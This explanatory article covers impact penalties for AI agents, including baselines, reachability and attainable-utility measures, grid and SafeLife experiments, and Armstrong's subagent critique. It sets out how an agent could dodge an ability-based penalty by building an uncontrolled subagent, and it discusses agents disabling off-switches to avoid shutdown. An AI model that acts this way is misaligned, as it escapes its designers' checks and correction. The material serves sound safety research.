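# Impact measures for AI agents and indirect action through delegation

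## Side effects, impact penalties and acting through others

An impact measure assigns a number to how much an AI agent's action changes the world, or changes what the agent can do in it. Designers multiply that number by a weight, λ, and subtract the result, called the impact penalty, from the agent's task reward. They hope the agent will finish its task and leave almost everything else unchanged. However, most of the measures researchers have studied refer to the agent's own actions, and an agent can also change the world by building, programming or directing another system, called a subagent.

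*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) describes a robot on a grid that earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. The designers penalise the robot for getting into a position from which it could press a red button sooner than from its starting square. Armstrong offers as a possible reason that a robot lingering near the red button has a small chance of getting out into the real world. The penalty is zero as long as the robot stays at least eight squares away. The short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one, so a robot under a heavy penalty takes a longer corridor. But the robot can also assemble a subagent from three loose parts beside it. The subagent takes the short corridor, passes directly above the red button and presses the blue one. The original robot incurs no penalty because it has not moved and could not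 reach the red button any sooner than before.

That walk raises the questions of whose action it was and whether the penalty counts it. Armstrong's answer to the second depends on whether the subagent obeys the robot. If the robot can shout "go south!" and the subagent obeys, one shout is enough to get the red button pressed, so the penalty rises much as if the robot stood there itself. The robot can avoid this increase only by giving up some control over the machine it has built.

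A commenter under the post compared the question of whose action it was to a case in which Alice and Bob's son, Carl, walks around and breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on Carl's age and much else, and people settle such cases with a complicated set of rules. The commenter doubted that a short formula could replace those rules in a complex environment. Alex Turner, who had devised one of the measures that Armstrong was criticising, replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures had already scaled well. Turner is right that a penalty doesn't require deciding who is to blame, but it does require a rule for which consequences to count, and in the grid world that rule leaves out the subagent's walk.

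### The side-effect problem

Impact measures were originally meant to limit side effects. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need in order to achieve its objective. For example, suppose a robot has to cross a room and a vase stands in its direct path. The robot could go around the vase, but its reward does not take vases into account, so it goes straight through.

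A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract reward for breaking it. But Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the same robot might do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and nobody can list them all. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

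The problem is older than modern machine learning. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. It also describes a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. The paper proposes two kinds of constraint. Under "dont-disturb", the agent must never make a listed condition false, even if a human orders it to, so the software agent would have to archive a file before deleting it, or else refuse. Under "restore", the agent may make a condition false while it works but must make it true again by the end, as far as its goal allows. Both constraints protect only the conditions that someone has listed.

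In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain the difficulty of avoiding side effects by splitting the reward into two parts. The first covers the task, and designers usually get it roughly right because the task is what they are thinking about. The second covers how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task, and it has to include everything that should stay the same. They connect this with the frame problem of classical AI, the difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it alters. The case for a general penalty on large changes rests on an observation they take from earlier work, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large unplanned change is more likely to hurt than to help. Such a penalty is a coarse substitute for the second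 part of the reward.

Krakovna gave another reason for interest in the idea, which is that many of the catastrophes people fear from very capable AI can be seen as side effects. In the standard thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips converts the Earth into paperclips along the way. Human values are hard to specify, but "do not change much" might be easier, and an agent that followed that rule would at least not wreck the world, even if its goal were wrong.

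### Penalising change, and whose change it is

Armstrong made an early proposal of this kind in 2012, in *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, which describes one AI acting through another. A master AI's only action is to write the source code of a disciple AI. The code travels down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. If the code survives, the disciple makes paperclips. The master predicts the future with and without the disciple, and receives a penalty for the difference. To compare the two futures, Armstrong suggested a huge list of measurements, including the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage in every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses.

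Whatever the disciple does to those figures counts against the master, because the penalty is based on the difference between two worlds, regardless of who caused it. But Armstrong conceded that a disciple could in theory take over the cosmos while leaving GDP and the other figures about the same. A commenter also objected that the penalty would itself give the AI a reason to exert enormous power, because the AI would try to cancel every incidental effect of its own existence and force the world back onto the course it would otherwise have taken.

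Amodei and colleagues, who cite Armstrong's post, began with a cruder penalty on the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state. They called this very naive, because the agent would resist every change, including the natural course of events and the actions of other people. Krakovna gives the example of a human about to eat a sandwich. Once the sandwich is eaten, nobody can do anything else with it, so an agent that aims to keep the world's possibilities open has a reason to take it away.

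Krakovna and her co-authors tested this in a simulated grid where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a human who will eat it. The agent's task is to get to the other side of the belt. An agent with no penalty ignored the sushi. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent had an incentive to push the sushi off the belt, an unwanted behaviour that Krakovna calls interference. That incentive vanished when the penalty compared the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, since the human would have eaten the sushi then too. Krakovna also warned that the grid is an imperfect test. A penalty for making the starting state unreachable should have produced interference as well, and it failed to do so only because no action in the grid leads back to the starting state.

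Weld and Etzioni had met a related problem more than twenty years earlier. Their basic system assumed that the agent was the only cause of change. They then considered adding a name to each constraint to specify whose violations the agent should prevent: its own, Sam's, or everyone's. They saw that the agent wouldn't know what Sam was trying to achieve, so it might tidy up while Sam was still working. It might also watch for violations instead of following its orders.

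The usual fix, which also worked in the sushi example, is to compare the actual world with one in which the agent is passive. Krakovna credits *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) with introducing this comparison. Amodei and colleagues noticed early on that stopping is not always passive, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Still, the comparison keeps the agent from being penalized for what other people do. Armstrong's grid world shows the opposite mistake, in which the agent causes an effect and isn't penalized for it.

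That mistake arose when researchers stopped comparing states of the world and began comparing the agent's abilities. The passive comparison alone does not cause it, since the 2012 proposal used one and still covered the disciple. Researchers had good reasons to switch. A raw comparison of states depends heavily on how the designer describes them; Amodei and colleagues ask whether a spinning fan is a constant environment or a constantly changing one. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell an argument in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Compared with that much displaced mass, killing every human is a trivial change. Krakovna has come to think that no measure can be both useful and wholly neutral about what people value.

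Designers may also want to limit what an agent could do, not only what it does. Amodei and colleagues, for example, would prefer that their cleaning robot leave its water bucket outside any room where a spill could ruin electronic equipment, even when it has no plan to clean in there. A penalty on change doesn't apply until the water spills, whereas a penalty on ability can apply as soon as the robot brings in the bucket. But a penalty on ability must specify whose ability it measures, and the obvious candidate is the agent itself. Such measures are indexical, meaning they refer to what this particular agent could do, as the word "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

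### States, actions and values

Researchers define an ability precisely using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes one action at each time step and what happens next depends only on the current state and that action. In the examples below, a robot on a grid earns a reward of 1 when it first reaches a button.

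| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State, *s* | What the model records about the world at one moment | The robot is three squares from the button and the vase is whole |
| Action, *a* | A move open to the agent; the no-op, ∅, is the action of doing nothing | Step east |
| Transition, *T* | The rule that gives the next state, or the odds of several next states | A step onto the vase's square leads to a state with a broken vase |
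| Reward, *R* | The number the agent receives in a state | 1 on first reaching the button, otherwise 0 |
| Policy, *π* | A rule that picks the agent's actions | "Always step towards the button" |
| Discount factor, *γ* | A number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay | With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now |
| Value of a state, *V*(*s*) | The most discounted reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards | Three squares away: 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 |
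| Value of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*) | The same, if the agent takes *a* first and then acts as well as it can | One wasted turn, three squares away: 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 |

In symbols, for a reward function *R*,

*V*(*s*) = max over policies *π* of E[ *R*(*s*₀) + *γR*(*s*₁) + *γ*²*R*(*s*₂) + … ], starting from *s*₀ = *s*,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*) + *γ* E[ *V*(*s*′) ],

where E stands for the average over chance and *s*′ is the state that follows *a*. The value of a state equals the value of the best action in it. Three squares from the button, a step towards it has *Q* ≈ 0.73, a turn of doing nothing has 0.66, and a step away has 0.59, since the robot must then walk back.

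Discounting also lets a measure register repairable damage. In Krakovna's example, a robot breaks a vase that it could mend. The robot can still reach states in which the vase is whole, but reaching them takes longer, so their discounted value is lower than if it had gone around the vase.

Designers can compute *V* for a reward other than the one the agent is pursuing. In Armstrong's grid, the robot pursues the blue button, and the designers compute *V* for a reward on the red one. A reward used only for measurement in this way is called an auxiliary reward, and its *V* is the agent's attainable utility for that reward. This *V* rises as the robot walks towards the red button, and the designers can penalise the rise.

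The maximum in the definition is taken over the robot's own policies. The transition rule covers the subagent's behaviour as part of the environment, along with the conveyor belt and the vase. If a shout from the robot would redirect the subagent, *V* accounts for everything the robot could achieve by shouting, because shouting is one of its actions. But if the subagent ignores the robot, none of the robot's policies can steer it, so the subagent may stand one step from the red button without changing the robot's *V*.

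### The debate of 2018 to 2020

The argument centred on two indexical measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. Relative reachability came from Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli presented attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which they revised until June 2020. Early in 2020 Armstrong published a post titled *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, and on 24 February he published the illustrated account with the red and blue buttons. Both belong to his sequence *Subagents and impact measures*. Turner replied that Armstrong's question was the main open challenge left in impact measurement.

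According to Naiff and Goel's account of the result, a penalty that keeps an agent from losing abilities still works when subagents are introduced, but an agent may be able to avoid a penalty on gaining abilities by building a subagent.

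## How an impact measure decides what an agent may do

Most impact penalties share one form. At each step the agent receives

task reward − *λ* · *d*(*s*, *b*),

where *s* is the actual state of the world, *b* is the baseline, and *d* is a deviation measure, a rule that turns the difference between the two states into a number. Lindner and colleagues sort the published proposals by baseline, deviation measure and weight, since a designer can choose each of them separately.

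### Prices and budgets

Suppose a robot stands three steps from a red button. The robot gets an auxiliary reward of 1 when it reaches the button, and the discount factor *γ* is 0.9. The baseline is the state the robot would be in if it did nothing this turn. The deviation is the absolute difference in attainable utility between that state and the actual one.

| Action | Steps from the button afterwards | Attainable utility | Deviation |
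|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0 |
| Step closer | 2 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Step away | 4 | 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 | 0.0729 |

Suppose also that stepping closer earns a reward of 0.05 on the robot's task and the other two actions earn nothing. At *λ* = 1, stepping closer scores 0.05 − 0.081 = −0.031 and doing nothing scores zero, so the robot stays where it is. At *λ* = 0.5, stepping closer scores 0.05 − 0.0405 = 0.0095, so the robot takes the step. Its choice changes at *λ* ≈ 0.62, where the penalty equals the reward.

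An agent will therefore take a penalized action if the task reward exceeds the penalty. Even at *λ* = 1, the robot would step closer for any task reward above 0.081. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that a powerful AI might accept a huge penalty to gain an even larger task reward. They proposed capping the task reward at a level the AI could get close to without much difficulty, and leaving the penalty uncapped.

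A budget limits how much deviation the robot may cause. If the designers forbid every action with a deviation above 0.08, the robot may step away from the button but not closer to it, however large the reward for the task. The effect of a budget also depends on whether it covers each step or the whole walk. The walk to the button takes three steps, with deviations of 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1. A limit of 0.1 per step allows all three, while a limit of 0.1 on the total stops the robot after the first.

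In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain why they prefer penalties to hard constraints. They accept that hard constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid. But a general rule such as "never make the starting state unreachable" would prevent a robot from ever making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. Under a penalty, the robot can still make the omelette if the reward is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs. It would not walk through a vase to save a few seconds, because the benefit is smaller than the penalty for breaking the vase.

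The two approaches are closer mathematically than they look. Lindner and colleagues point out that *λ* can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, so that an agent that maximises reward minus penalty behaves just like one that maximises reward under some fixed limit. A designer who picks a value of *λ* therefore also picks a limit, usually without knowing what it is.

Finding a good *λ* is hard. A common method is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer skips it. In the example, the robot starts to work once *λ* falls below about 0.62. If some harmful action becomes worth taking at 0.61, a designer who lowers *λ* in steps of 0.1 goes from 0.7, where the robot does nothing, to 0.6, where it works but also takes the harmful action.

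### Three baselines

The sushi test used both the starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began. The example used the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing only at the last step.

The differences show up when the robot takes several steps. Suppose it walks two steps towards the red button and then waits there. With the stepwise baseline, it incurs deviations of 0.081 and 0.09, then nothing more. The other two baselines coincide here because nothing else in the room moves. With either of them, the robot incurs 0.081, then 0.171, then another 0.171 for every turn it waits. Under these baselines, the deviation falls to zero if the robot walks back to its original square. The stepwise baseline gives it no such reason to return, because it penalises the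 two steps back as much as the two steps forward.

A vase on a conveyor belt shows the trouble each baseline can cause. The vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt. The starting-state baseline gives even a robot with an unrelated job a reason to lift the vase off, which is interference, as with the sushi.

In 2020 Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave interference an exact definition. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent has no job and receives only the side-effect term. Let *W*(*π*) be the discounted total that the agent then expects from following policy *π*, and let *π*′ be the default policy, such as always doing nothing. An incentive to interfere exists if some policy *π* has

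*W*(*π*) > *W*(*π*′).

In other words, an agent with no task should have nothing to gain by departing from the default.

Now suppose the robot's job is to take the vase off the belt. The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the robot did nothing and the vase broke. The intact vase therefore counts as a deviation, and the robot is penalized at every step until it breaks. The robot can collect its reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. With that baseline, the robot is penalized only once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

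However, some offsetting is desirable. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. People would want the agent to close the door. With the stepwise baseline, the agent may incur a penalty for the future breakage when it opens the door. But once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the inaction baseline.

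Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by what the agent undoes, which is a means to the task when it closes the door and the task's purpose when it breaks the vase. One could keep the inaction baseline and protect the purpose by rewarding every state in which the task is complete, but they see problems with this too. A reward big enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be big enough to make it ignore side effects. Many tasks have no point of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that designers still need a better baseline.

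Both inaction baselines also have the dropped-box problem, because doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but then the designer has to work out a safe default for every task.

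### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline does not capture delayed consequences. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so little has changed. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the agent's earlier action, so the vase is broken there too.

An inaction rollout is meant to catch delayed effects. The designer simulates a series of further steps in which the agent does nothing, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. In the first future the vase falls off the belt, and in the second it was never on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at one chosen time step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all future steps, giving less weight to later ones.

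The size of the gap is clearest with an off-switch. Suppose the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step that it stays on. If the agent disables the switch on the first step, it can collect 1/(1 − *γ*). If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so its attainable utility is only 1 lower, and the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. If the penalty is instead measured against a rollout in which the agent does nothing on both steps and shuts down, it is 1/(1 − *γ*). At *γ* = 0.996, the value in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is 250 instead of 1.

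A rollout of pure inaction can also mislead, because it assumes that the agent will do nothing after the action being evaluated. As Lindner and colleagues put it, the agent may jump but cannot plan its landing. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

### Gains and losses

When the deviation measure concerns abilities, the designer must also decide whether to count gains, losses or both. Krakovna and colleagues write the general form as

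*d*(*s*, *b*) = Σₓ *w*ₓ · *f*( *V*ₓ(*b*) − *V*ₓ(*s*) ),

where *x* runs over a list of things the agent might want to achieve, *V*ₓ is the agent's ability to achieve *x*, and *w*ₓ is a weight. The function *f* settles the question. With *f*(*z*) = max(*z*, 0), only losses count. With *f*(*z*) = |*z*|, gains count as much as losses.

In the red-button example, a losses-only measure assigns a penalty of 0.0729 to the step away from the button and none to the step closer. The robot could walk right up to the button without penalty, so the measure would fail if the designers wanted to keep the robot away.

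Turner and colleagues use the example of an off-switch to justify penalising an agent for gaining abilities. In the baseline, the agent is off and can do nothing, so escaping shutdown counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it. Once the agent has escaped, its designers cannot correct its reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

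Neither version of *f* distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. An AI running the plant would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of *λ* solves this, because the AI would release the toxic waste unless *λ* were high enough to shut down the plant. The designer has to put some information about what people value into the deviation measure itself.

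### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal grew out of the list of measurements in Armstrong's 2012 post. Designers choose millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same readings count as the same world. Let *X* be the event that the AI is switched on, ¬*X* the event that it never is, and *v* one complete set of readings. The penalty term is

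max over *v* of | P(*v* | *X*) − P(*v* | ¬*X*) |.

If a set of readings has a probability of 0.3 with the AI on and 0.1 with it off, the term is at least 0.2. The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to take the readings. The designers must leave out facts that depend directly on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. They can include a whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

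Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities because small causes can have large, unpredictable effects. Their example is an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. The breakfast changed the result, but it did not make Alice's victory more likely in advance, so it should count as a small impact.

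The formula may also miss some changes to the world. With billions of variables, almost every complete set of readings is extremely improbable, so the maximum is large only if the AI makes a particular future likely or rules out one that was likely before. An AI that pushes the world towards a narrow target would do that, but one that spreads the probability over many different futures might not. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer ways of measuring the difference. They also concede that an extremely powerful AI might control the world and set the readings as it pleases, so the measure has to deter the AI before it gains that control.

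### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure the agent's ability to get from one state to another. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies *π* of E[ *γ*^*N* ],

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* under policy *π*. A state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729 at *γ* = 0.9, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

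The simplest penalty built on this is 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But it takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the losses over every state:

*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ_y max( *R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0 ),

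where |*S*| is the number of states. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach and adds to the sum. The cost is in the computation, since the exact measure needs the reachability of every state from every other.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replace the states with a set of auxiliary rewards *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ. For each one, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in state *s* when the reward is *R*ᵢ. The penalty is

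PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) |.

This has the stepwise baseline built in, because ∅ is the action of doing nothing now, and the absolute value counts both gains and losses. The agent's full reward in the 2019 version is

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*), with SCALE(*s*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Without it, the formula gives slightly smaller deviations than the red-button table, 0.0729 and 0.0656, because action values include one extra step of discounting. The robot's decisions stay the same at both values of *λ*. With scaling, the penalty for the step closer is 0.0729/0.6561, or one ninth. At *λ* = 0.5 the weighted penalty is 0.056, more than the 0.05 the robot gains from the step, so it stays put. Without scaling, it would have moved at the same *λ*, so settings of *λ*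 do not carry over from one version of a measure to another.

Relative reachability is roughly the special case that uses one auxiliary reward per state and counts only losses. The general form lets designers use only a few rewards. They can draw these at random, choose ones related to the agent's task, or even use the task reward itself.

The hope behind random rewards is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have specified. For example, spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, including that one.

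### Which measures are indexical

Naiff and Goel class both reachability and attainable utility as indexical, because the maximum in each formula is taken over one agent's policies. If two robots are in the same room, one three steps from the red button and the other ten, the attainable utility of the button is 0.729 for the first and about 0.35 for the second, even though the state of the room is the same for both.

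The "twenty billion questions" measure is not indexical in this sense, because the variables it tracks, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, have the same value for every agent. Its baseline does refer to the agent, since it is the world in which this AI was never switched on.

The difference does not depend on whether a formula contains goals. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested taking a large set of utility functions and measuring how much the expected value of each one changes when we learn that the AI was switched on. This resembles attainable utility preservation, but it measures how well the world actually turns out by each standard rather than how well the agent could make it turn out if it tried.

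### Experiments on small grids

In 2018 and 2019, researchers tested these choices on grids small enough for an agent to learn the value of every state. Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with several deviation measures and trained an agent on each combination for 10,000 episodes, averaging over 20 runs. They scored the results from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour.

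In the vase environment, the agent received a reward of 50 for lifting the vase off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the score fell to 0 because the agent lifted the vase and then put it back. Every penalty performed well with the stepwise baseline. In another environment, a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push the box aside or take a shorter route that pushed it into a corner, where nobody could retrieve it. The simple difficulty-of-return penalty scored 0 with every baseline because both moves are irreversible and receive the same maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1.

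These scores show what each penalty can do with a well-chosen weight. The researchers tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, a score that a real-world designer would not have.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five grids, with 30 random auxiliary rewards and *λ* = 0.67 by default. In "Options" the agent must avoid pushing a crate into a corner, and in "Damage" it must avoid bumping into a person. In "Correction" it should leave an off-switch alone. "Offset" contains the vase on the belt, and in "Interference" the agent should let a pallet pass on its way to a person. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

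| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, full version | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same without rollouts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The same with starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| The same with inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The same counting only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
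| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, only losses) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Each failure is what the argument for the corresponding design choice would predict. Relative reachability fails exactly where its baseline and losses-only rule suggest it should, and Turner and colleagues thought it would pass all five grids if it used the stepwise baseline and the absolute value. So the table is better evidence for those two choices than for using attainable utility instead of reachability. The random rewards did surprisingly well, since five were enough to prevent side effects.

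The two groups disagree about one result. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, but Turner's agent disabled it. The choice of the weight *λ* may explain the difference, since Turner's agent also left the switch alone once *λ* exceeded 1.

### SafeLife

A grid with a few dozen states and one possible accident is a weak test. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder one based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around a 26-by-26 board and can create or destroy adjacent cells. It earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red patterns. Damaging the fragile green patterns nearby does not change its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where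 they would have been without the agent.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, and tested them on 100 fixed boards per task. On still boards, the penalty made agents somewhat safer but worse at their tasks. In the building task, a penalty weight of 1 cut side effects on green cells from 0.35 to 0.21 of the maximum and lowered task performance from 0.48 to 0.42. Larger weights pushed the agent towards doing nothing.

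The results were much worse on boards with spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random. In the removal task, a weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance to the yellow patterns from 0.09, about the level of random noise, to 0.91, and average episode length rose from 131 steps to 988. The agent was destroying the new cells to return the board to its starting state. This is another case of interference, and it occurred in a setting that nobody had built specifically to reveal it.

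*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife. The agent could not learn the values of many random rewards over billions of states, so the paper used just one auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the task, while *λ* rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

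On the easiest building task, the agent with the attainable-utility penalty caused 27.8 per cent as many side effects as an agent trained without a penalty. With more green cells on the board, it caused 63 per cent as many and earned less reward. On the removal task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects, and the crude starting-state penalty did much better. The attainable-utility agent did better on boards with spawners, where it earned 111 per cent of the unpenalised agent's reward with 39 per cent of its side effects. The agent with the starting-state penalty wandered about on those boards and usually earned nothing.

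The method works in some large, random environments without any description of what counts as a side effect. But the main comparison tested the agents on the same boards they had trained on, usually eight at a time. In a separate test with a new board for every episode, some settings still reduced side effects without lowering the reward. The agent's behavior was still sensitive to the weight *λ*. At a final *λ* of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether.

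*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, on the grounds that most earlier work had used only grids simple enough to solve with a table of values.

### A test with language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. It keeps the form of the attainable-utility penalty but uses scores from several overseers, usually smaller models. Each overseer gives a score *q*ᵢ to every action the agent is considering. The penalty is Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|, where *a*₀ is a cautious default action. An overseer may score anything, so the penalty is indexical only if the scores concern the agent's own abilities.

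The method also removes the need to guess *λ*. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations, *α*, and after each step the system updates the weight:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* · (loss − *α*).

With a step size *η* of 0.1 and a target *α* of 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises *λ* by 0.09, and a step with no loss lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss cannot exceed the target if the default action is harmless, at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default, and the system observes each loss.

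One test of this method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled the unethical choices. In one game, an agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and earned an average reward of 54. With a target violation rate of 10 per cent, the actual rate was 10.9 per cent and the average reward was 49. An agent that always took the default earned 35. In a separate test on real software bugs, weaker models reviewed a stronger agent's code, and the share of deliberately flawed patches also stayed close to the target.

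The guarantee covers an average, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A system that raises *λ* only after a failure gives little protection against a failure that can happen only once.

None of these experiments gave the agent another AI system to build or instruct. The agent in the five 2019 grids can move in four directions or do nothing. Two of the grids contain a person, and the agent can bump into them or deprive them of a pallet but can't ask them for anything. The first version of SafeLife has no tasks with several agents, but it comes closest because a pattern the agent lays down can keep moving and growing after the agent has left. On an infinite grid, such patterns can carry out any computation, though Wainwright and Eckersley expected less capable agents to manage only simple, stable shapes.

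## What an agent can do through requests, programs and memory

The agents in the five grids of 2019 had so few moves that a designer could see at a glance everything they could do. The robot in Armstrong's examples also has a short list of actions. It can step to a neighbouring square, do nothing, or use its arms to manipulate anything in the eight squares around it. An agent's nominal action set is the set of actions that a formal model lists for it. Its effective action space is everything it can bring about by using those actions, including what it can get other systems to do. The two hardly differ for an agent that can only walk, but Armstrong's robot can build a second robot and talk to it, so its effective action space includes whatever it can get the second robot to do.

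Turner noted in a 2020 comment on *Appendix* that the example implicitly also let the robot issue requests to the subagent and program it with arbitrary non-Markovian policies, meaning rules of behaviour that depend on past events. He considered this expansion of the robot's abilities valid but wanted to make it explicit. Armstrong replied that these abilities were a subset of the robot's power to manipulate anything nearby, but agreed that they were worth pointing out.

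### Why the expansion changes the numbers

Armstrong is right that the robot needs no new action. Fitting parts together and entering a program both consist of manipulating nearby objects, just as writing a novel consists of a long series of keystrokes. But it is hard to tell from a list of single actions what long sequences of them can achieve, and a designer who overlooks those sequences will miscalculate the agent's attainable utility.

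Suppose the robot is ten steps from the red button, and an auxiliary reward pays 1 when any machine first reaches it. With *γ* = 0.9, the robot's attainable utility from walking is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. Now suppose the robot can assemble a fast cart in two turns. It then takes one turn to ask the cart to go to the button, and the cart arrives two turns later. This plan takes five turns, so the robot's attainable utility is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 even before it starts building the cart.

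If the designer considers only walking, the value starts at 0.349 and jumps to 0.729 when the cart is ready. A fuller calculation, which includes the option of building the cart, starts at 0.590 and rises to 0.656 after one turn of building and 0.729 after two. Building an obedient cart therefore raises the value much as walking towards the button does.

Stating the action space corrects that miscalculation but does not answer Armstrong's criticism. His robot can choose what kind of machine to build, and the machine's program affects the robot's attainable utility even when the designer calculates that utility perfectly. Turner's comment therefore helps distinguish a model that omits some of the agent's abilities from a measure that fails even when the model includes them all.

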